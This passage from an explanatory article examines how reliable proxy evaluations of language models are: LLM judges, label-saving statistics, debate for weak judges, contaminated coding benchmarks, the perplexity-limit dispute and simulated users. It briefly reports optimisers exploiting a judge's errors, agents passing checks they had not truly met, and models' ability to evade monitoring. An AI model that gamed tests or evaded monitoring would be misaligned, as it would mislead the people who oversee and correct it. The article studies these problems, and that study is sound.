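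Savings this large are consistent with the 1/(1 − ρ²) limit, which applies when each model's bias has to be estimated from its own labels. The 14-fold figure leaves out the cost of the test labels. That cost matters more when people supply the gold scores, because they charge more than GPT-5, whose gold scores in the study cost only about 16 times as much as the judge's. At the doctors' rate of $6.40 per label, the 250 labels would cost $1,600, and testing the other four models with 200 labels each would add $5,120. The total of $6,720 is still far below the $160,000 for rating all 25,000 answers.

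Passing the test doesn't prove that the correction is accurate. If the errors of the converted scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 200 labels measure the average error with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The test easily detects a bias of 31 points, but it misses a bias of 2 points about half the time. When two models may differ by only 2 points, the team should use the new labels to correct the score, as prediction-powered inference does, instead of only testing it.

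The curve also depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the labelled sample. A judge's score of 70 is more likely to belong to a good answer if most answers are good. Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Rogan and Gladen's on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where the first answer was better in about half. When the labelled sample had the same share, their confidence intervals were about nine times narrower than Rogan and Gladen's. But when they changed the labelled sample's share to 30% or 70%, their estimate was off by about 14 points, while Rogan and Gladen's stayed within 1 point.

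### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With few gold labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps these estimates within plausible limits. The method estimates how often a model fails (for example, by giving unsafe answers), how often the judge catches failures, and how often it wrongly flags acceptable answers.

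The human-labelled answers set a range for each of the judge's two rates. If people find ten failures and the judge catches eight of them, the 75% interval for its detection rate is about 60% to 88%. The method then finds the failure rate and judge rates that best fit all the human and judge labels, while keeping the judge's rates within their ranges.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Adding about 10% more gold labels would give a similar reduction. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. In both main tests the judge was a much larger model than the one under evaluation, so the results provide little evidence about judging stronger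 models.

The estimate can be biased if the ranges exclude the judge's true rates, and adding more judge scores doesn't fix this. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 6% of acceptable answers. A team that assumed a false alarm rate of 5% would estimate a failure rate of 3.2%. If it instead assumed a detection rate of 89%, its estimate would still be about 2%.

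Shen and colleagues also calculate the gain if a team knew the judge's error rates exactly. With 100 gold labels, 2,000 judge-only labels and a correlation of 0.5, the sample efficiency factor would be 6 instead of 1.3. Most of the value of the judge's scores therefore depends on knowing its error rates on the model being evaluated, and learning those rates requires gold labels.

### Debiasing without gold labels

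Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's total error without identifying its cause. Other methods try to remove a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, using only the judge's own verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that a common version of this can't separate bias from quality. It assumes that the judge's choice between answers A and B depends on:

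(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

The method estimates c, the strength of the bias, along with the quality of every answer. Suppose the judge prefers long answers to short ones by one unit. Its verdicts would be the same whether the long answers were one unit better and c were zero, or the two groups were equally good and c were one. Xu and colleagues found that different values of c fit 48 sets of real verdicts equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

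A debiased score therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. When better answers really are longer, the correction removes some of their advantage. In simulations, the correction helped only when the correlation between quality and the suspected feature was below a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. It improved results on LLMBar, where many of the worse answers were designed to look better, but worsened them on SummEval and on Nectar, another set of ranked answers.

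The benefit also depends on the judge. In a controlled test, judges had to find the five fully correct answers in a set of 30 where elaborate wording was unrelated to correctness. The correction raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%, and five cheap judges gained between 20 and 32 percentage points. Frontier models gained nothing because elaborate wording did little to bias their scores. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

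A few gold labels can show whether a correction is safe. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if it improves agreement with the gold labels on a small set of answers. When the set had at least ten answers, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 decisions, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

Another solution is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The two are equal in quality by design, so a consistent preference for the long version reveals a bias toward length. This works only if the team can rewrite the answers without adding or losing anything that matters, since a longer version that also explains a drug's side effects may deserve its higher score.

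## Models stronger than the judge and models trained towards the proxy

Evaluators most want proxy scores for the newest models, for which an old correlation is least reliable. A new model may know things the judge doesn't, so the judge marks its correct answers wrong. Its developer may also have trained it to do well on the proxy, which can raise the score without raising the quality. In both cases, the correlation on the checking set can be real and still not hold for the new model.

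### How a judge reverses the order of stronger models

Suppose a judge grades a test of ten yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. The judge's own answers are right on questions 1 to 7 and wrong on 8 to 10. Seven models take the test. The weakest gets only questions 1 to 4 right, the next gets 1 to 5 right, and so on up to the strongest, which gets all ten right.

| Correct answers (gold score) | Answers the judge marks correct (proxy score) | Proxy bias |
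|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 5 | 8 | +3 |
| 6 | 9 | +3 |
| 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 8 | 9 | +1 |
| 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 10 | 7 | −3 |

The weakest model scores 7 because it gives the same wrong answers as the judge to questions 8 to 10. The next three models get the same three undeserved points, so the correlation among the first four is exactly 1. Once a model is better than the judge, each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and lowers the model's score by a point. Among the three strongest models the correlation is −1, and the perfect model ties with the weakest one. A team that had checked only the first four models would have seen a perfect correlation and a constant bias, with no sign that stronger models would score lower.

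Dorner and colleagues prove in general that if a judge grades yes-or-no answers against its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right, then the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Real models don't meet the second condition exactly, but the paper cites earlier research in which the better of two classifiers was usually right on nearly all the items the weaker one got right.

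With four options per question, two wrong answers often differ, so models get less undeserved credit. If wrong answers matched a third of the time, the three strongest models would score about 7.7, 7.3 and 7, still in reverse order but nearly tied. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, which has four options. To illustrate the reversal, they corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create artificial models that were strictly better, then graded them all against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate. They also had Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, grade the ten models that led one MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. This badly scrambled the ranking of these real models but didn't fully reverse it.

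### How much bias an agreement rate allows

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters on MT-Bench does not rule out large errors in a model's average score, because an agreement rate counts errors without regard to their direction. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models. Its only errors are passing 15 bad answers from model A and rejecting 15 good answers from model B, so it is right 85% of the time on both. If 55 of A's answers and 80 of B's are good, the judge reports 70 for A and 65 for B, which puts A 5 points ahead when it is actually 25 points behind.

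With an agreement rate of r, a model's measured score can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two models are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 30 points when agreement is 85%. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the correct ranking of such models would require agreement above 99% on each model.

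This result is a worst case. It shows only that a judge with 85% agreement could rank models badly. Most judges make errors in both directions, and these partly cancel. That is how two judges in Han and Kim's study ranked nine models almost as users did, despite low agreement on single answers.

### Why judges save fewer gold labels on strong models

A team can remove the bias by collecting gold labels for the new model, as in prediction-powered inference. But the judge saves fewer of these labels when the new model is strong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the model's own score, then:

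ρ² ≤ 1/2

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores across that model's answers. The sample efficiency factor can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), so it is at most 2, which means the judge can save at most half of the gold labels. The theorem covers pass-or-fail gold scores, and it applies to any cheap grader, including crowd workers who are less accurate than the model.

For example, suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge then makes 10 errors, as many as there are bad answers to find.

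| The judge's ten errors | ρ² | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 good answers | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Rejects 5 good answers, passes 5 bad ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Passes 10 bad answers | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the judge finds all ten bad answers, but half of its rejections are false alarms. In the last row, it passes every answer, so its verdicts contain no information. The judge must improve as models do. Once a model scores 95%, only a judge with more than 95% agreement can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

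The 2024 experiments were consistent with this limit. On MMLU, the largest possible factor was below 2, often well below, for every model except the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced the experts who compared six models' answers, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Judges did slightly better when they gave probabilities instead of verdicts. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the factor rose just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

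### A test on models from 2026

A more recent study, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), found no reversal. In it, 47 experts wrote 413 problems from European business, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Six models answered every problem. Two experts graded each answer independently, which took more than 4,000 hours in all. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not one of the six, then graded the same answers with the same rating scale and checklists.

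| Model | Experts, 1–5 scale | Judge, 1–5 scale | Experts, checklist | Judge, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts on both measures, with a Pearson's r of 0.99 for each. But it exaggerated the differences between models. On the checklists, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points in the experts' scores and by 9.9 in the judge's, so a buyer who saw only the judge's scores might pay too much for the better model.

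The judge also agreed with single experts more closely (Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact of the judge's exaggerated scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because stretching all the differences equally leaves a rank correlation unchanged. The judge's scores probably also contain less random error than a single expert's.

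The study is only weak evidence about judges that are less capable than the models they grade, because the judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, didn't attempt the problems itself. The six models' scores were also far apart, which makes the models easier to rank correctly. By the experts' standard for a solved problem, Fable 5 solved 57% and Mistral Large solved 18%. The judge also had the experts' checklists, so it didn't need to work out what a good answer should contain.

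### When checking is easier than solving

The limit of 2 assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but judging is often easier. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less skill than completing one. Dorner and colleagues calculate that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible factor is 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore have a factor of up to 4, and one that makes a fifth as many could have a factor of up to 10.

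Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how often models solved tasks and how often they correctly judged proposed answers, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A checker that approved every answer would be right only as often as the answers were, or about 60% to 74% of the time, so these models could detect errors. If a model solves 70% of the problems and the judge is right 85% of the time, the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

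However, these models were checking answers from a model as strong as themselves, and a weaker judge may not have the same advantage. The tasks also have definite solutions that a program can verify. In a research proposal, by contrast, a flaw may lie in an assumption that nobody wrote down, and finding it can take as much knowledge as writing a good proposal.

### Reference answers and tools

A judge with a reference answer can compare a response to it instead of solving the problem. For example, a grader who can't do calculus can still see that 12 doesn't match the 15 in the answer key. *Judge's Verdict* gave its judges reference answers and *EuroExec* gave its judge checklists, but neither study ran the same judges without these aids, so neither measured how much they helped.

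References also have to be correct, and experts have to write them. Paying for this is easier to justify than paying for ratings of answers, because each reference can be reused for every later model. References work best when a question has one right answer. When good answers can differ, a strong model may find a solution that the checklist's author didn't think of, and a judge that follows the checklist will mark it down.

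Tools can also reduce what the judge needs to know. A judge that can run a program doesn't have to work out whether it runs by reading the code. But a benchmark's tests can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programming problems from BigCodeBench, they found from the transcripts that some tests didn't match the written instructions, and they built a corrected version of the benchmark.

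### Debate as help for weak judges

In a debate, a second strong model helps the judge by looking for errors. The version that Elasky and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves the problem and argues for its answer.
2. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why.
3. Both may reply to each other.
4. A weaker judge, which sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, decides whether the answer is correct.

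The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the answer for itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Proposer and critic (tasks solved alone) | Judge (tasks solved alone) | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
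|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The gains came mainly from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the rate of wrong approvals, while the rate of wrong rejections stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later replies made no measurable difference, so a team could save money by asking for a single critique.

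Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a team can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

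Earlier results were also mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the evidence themselves, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that debate was the most successful of four methods of supervising stronger models, but all four became less successful as the gap in ability grew.

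None of this shows that debate ranks models correctly. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on single answers from one proposer at a time. A critic may be better at finding one model's errors than another's, which would create a new bias. A critic that is a copy of the proposer may also miss the errors they share. The method also needs a critic about as strong as the model under test, and for the strongest model at a given time, the only such critic may be that model itself.

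### When the proxy becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to a proxy through selection or training, and training does more damage.

Selection means choosing among existing models by their proxy scores. In the earlier example of ten similar models, only 1.7 points of the winner's 5.5-point lead over the average were real. If true scores (with a spread of T = 2) and the judge's biases (with a spread of B = 3) are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the lead is T²/(T² + B²), which is 4/13, or 31%. This share is the same for ten candidates as for a thousand. A wider search still finds better models on average, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more points.

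Training can produce models unlike any of the models used to check the judge. Suppose a judge's score is the quality of the answers plus a bonus for sounding confident. Past developers ignored the bonus, so it varied between models, independently of quality, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, compared with 10 for quality. The correlation between the judge's scores and quality was therefore 10/√104, or 0.98. A new developer then trains a model directly on the judge's scores. A week of training can add either 1 point of quality or 3 points of bonus, and training favours whatever raises the score fastest, so the model learns to sound confident. After ten weeks its score is 30 points higher and its quality hasn't changed. The correlation of 0.98 was measured on models that hadn't been trained on the judge's scores, so it doesn't apply to this one.

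Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports cases from several months of running automatic optimisers on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one, an LLM judge rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.96 points. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce that error. One rewrite left the judge unable to give usable ratings, so the evaluation software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. The average error fell to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the judge's real ratings were, and the system adopted that rewrite. A correlation would have exposed the problem, since a constant can't correlate with anything. In another case, agents had a pass rate of 100% when their true success rate was 68%.

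Wahi concludes that optimising against a judge favours outputs that benefit from its errors, so the errors don't average out. The evidence is a collection of incidents, not a controlled experiment, and people scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code. A model calibrated to their scores scored the rest. Still, the incidents show that the problem arises in ordinary work, without anyone intending to cheat. Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge's approval. A team can also keep some gold-labelled items that it never uses for training or selection. If the proxy score rises while the gold score on those items stays flat, the proxy has stopped tracking quality.

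### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how a widely used proxy can lose its value. The benchmark has AI agents fix real problems from open-source software projects, and a program runs tests on each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 because of increasing contamination, meaning that tasks or solutions had entered models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

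The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that three models (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) had memorised some of the original fixes. It adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals' models look better, although OpenAI's own model was one of the three. Contamination is a particular problem for comparisons because models may have memorised different numbers of fixes, which would bias their scores by different amounts. This can happen without any intent by the developer, because the fixes were public and models are trained on public code.

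OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became better at programming in that time, but we can't tell from the pass rate how much of the rise reflects better programming, because models that had learned only to pass these tests would show the same rise.

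### What maintainers think of patches that pass the tests

Finding out requires a gold standard. For a software fix, a natural one is whether the project's maintainers would accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

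METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. To make that adjustment, the researchers mixed in patches written by people and measured how often good work gets rejected. A summary of the study, daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), reports that acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem.

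If the gap between test pass rates and maintainers' acceptance rates were the same for every model, the ranking of models would stay the same. But LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model. If 60% of each of two models' patches pass the tests, maintainers might accept 30% of one model's patches and only 20% of the other's.

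The agents had no chance to revise a rejected patch after hearing the maintainer's objections, as a human programmer normally would, so METR doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. Tests that cover only part of the job would produce a gap even if no developer had optimized for them, so the gap doesn't prove Goodhart's law. A gap that widened over time would be stronger evidence, and the study found some sign of one. Acceptance by maintainers may have improved more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weaker than the main one.

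### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading AI companies disagreed about a proxy for a much larger decision, when to hold back the development of stronger models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is:

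log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and a lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and 0.76 means about 47%.

The case for this yardstick is that it has tracked progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He suggests that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until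 their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. The most direct is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards for solving tasks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

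| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Composite capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Perplexity fails the Prentice criterion from clinical trials, because models with the same perplexity differ in the outcome it stands in for, depending on how their developers trained them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them must have come from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

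Kaplan's other two objections are about how developers would respond if loss became a target. Developers normally want a proxy to make their models look good, but a limit would give them a reason to report a worse loss. Kaplan argues that they could easily do this without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

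Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.00, and the one that splits it into 130 tokens has 0.77. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead would make the scores comparable, provided that every company used the same test text and none had trained on it.

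Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements other than loss, but the two have yet to settle what happens when the measures conflict. For example, o3 could stay within a limit on loss while exceeding one on capability.

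## Simulated users and synthetic environments

A simulated user's mistakes can change the conversation being scored, while an LLM judge's mistakes can't, because the judge scores finished answers. If a simulated user gives an order number that a real customer would have forgotten, the agent's next step becomes easier and the rest of the conversation may go differently. The result can then be wrong even if the scoring is flawless, because no real customer would have had that conversation.

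### How a test with a simulated user works

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer and a program checks the result. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can't see the customer's instructions, so it has to ask for the information it needs.

The simulated customer replaces a recruited person. The database, a small synthetic environment, replaces a live booking or order system, where a wrong cancellation could strand a passenger. Researchers can also reset the database so that every agent starts with the same data.

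The program's verdict can differ from the customer's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues surveyed the human participants after 495 conversations with the agent. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Participants may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether a refund was recorded in the database. But even if a simulator reproduced τ-bench's success rate exactly, a company using it could still not know whether its customers were satisfied.

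### Rankings, success rates and behaviour

A simulator can match reality in its ranking of agents, in each agent's success rate, or in what happens within single sessions. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and agent B with 66%. Agent A is bad at asking for missing details, but the simulated customer gives every detail in its first message, so A scores 80% in simulation and B 74%. The proxy bias is +20 points for A and +8 for B, so the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. A bias of +8 for both would have preserved the ranking, although both success rates would still have been too high.

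A developer choosing between the two agents needs a simulation that ranks them correctly. Checking whether one agent meets a target requires an accurate success rate, and reading failed sessions to decide what to fix requires simulated users that behave realistically.

### Success rates with real people

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran all 115 retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then took three tasks at each number of successes from zero to five. This selection set the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

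The gap of about 5 points is an average in which larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with Americans. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 points over the six difficulty levels, a measure the paper calls expected calibration error.

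Part of this error comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks probably got that score by chance. A second set of simulated runs would have done better on them too. This can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the average over all 115 tasks was about 68%, and chance would more likely have raised the result. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

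Success also depended on who the customer was.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate almost equaled the simulated 50%, but only because errors of 11.7 points at individual difficulty levels canceled out. A company whose customers mostly speak another dialect would get a misleading success rate even from a simulator that was right on average for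 this group.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents' published scores are therefore hard to compare if their developers used different simulators.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested a stronger agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with their 451 human participants. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models among their 31 simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%. It was below 63.6% with four models trained specially to imitate users, which the paper attributes to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

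The simulators were wordier, politer and more cooperative than people. Participants wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They used polite expressions in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The participant typed only the name and postcode, later said they didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. When an agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

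The paper concludes that simulators put agents in an "easy mode", which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish which of the simulators' habits raise the agents' success rate. GPT-4o was polite, yet it had the smallest calibration error of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, at 9.6 points. The error between separate groups of people was 8.1 points. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. A simulator's behaviour and the success rates it produces therefore need separate checks.

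The gold standard is also imperfect because the participants were role-playing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of those with simulators. Some participants may have missed a detail in their instructions that a customer with a real problem would remember. If so, the true success rate with real customers is higher than the measured rate, and simulators inflate it less than these studies suggest.

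### A more favourable result

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, improved simulated users by giving each one the profile of a real person. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine AI assistants and rate the assistant from 1 to 10. In each conversation, the assistant either tutored the person on a maths problem or helped them write a document. GPT-4o then extracted profiles from these conversations, including how long people's messages were, how they responded to suggestions and what they wanted in a document. A simulator with such a profile held a new conversation with the same assistant, and an LLM judge rated the assistant.

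For the main result, they divided each task's conversations into 27 groups, by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. Profiles raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The table shows how the profile-based simulators did at other levels of averaging.

| Unit | Tutoring, Spearman | Documents, Spearman | Documents, Pearson |
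|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversation | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The document simulator has a high Pearson correlation and a low Spearman correlation, but neither is strong evidence of how good it is. People gave the assistant Phi-3 medium an average of 5.9 and Phi-3 small 7.5, while the other seven all scored between 8.4 and 8.9. The high Pearson correlation mostly reflects those two weak assistants, and the low Spearman correlation reflects the order of the other seven, which people rated almost equally. The 27 groups also contain only nine assistants. If people and the judge both rate some types of document higher, the correlation across groups rises even though the simulator is no better at ranking assistants.

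The low correlations for single conversations partly reflect differences between people. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of those cases only one reached the right answer. No simulator could predict both outcomes without knowing a lot about each person.

The human ratings can also be used to roughly separate the effect of the LLM judge from that of the simulated user. When the judge rated conversations with real people, its ratings correlated with theirs across the 27 groups at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When simulated users replaced the people as well, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. For documents, the simulated user therefore reduced accuracy more than the judge did.

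A conversation cost about $0.10 with a profile-based simulator and $5 to $7 with a person. However, the project spent about $50,000 on language models to develop and test the method, five times what it spent on human participants. That investment pays off only if the simulator stays valid for many later assistants.

Dou and colleagues also found that simulators whose messages looked more human didn't always give ratings closer to people's. A team therefore can't choose a simulator by style alone, and needs to know which realism scores reveal the faults that matter.

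### Breaking a simulator on purpose

One way to find out is to introduce a known fault and see whether the score falls. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a study from UCLA and the company Arena, did this with sessions in which real people had asked agents to build things such as web apps, games and designs. The procedure was:

1. A model extracts a profile from a real session, including the person's goal, requirements, style and conditions for stopping.
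2. A simulated user with this profile makes the same opening request to an agent and responds to what the agent produces.
3. The researchers repeat the session with the same agent and one deliberate fault in the simulated user.
4. They compare the realism scores of the normal and faulty versions over many sessions. A score detects the fault if it is reliably lower for the faulty version, with a 95% interval for the drop that excludes zero.

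They applied ten faults to three existing sets of realism measures, adapted from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together. The VISTA measures check whether the simulated user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goals. The SWE-Together measures check, among other things, whether the simulated user makes the same requests as the original person.

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
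|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States all requirements at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
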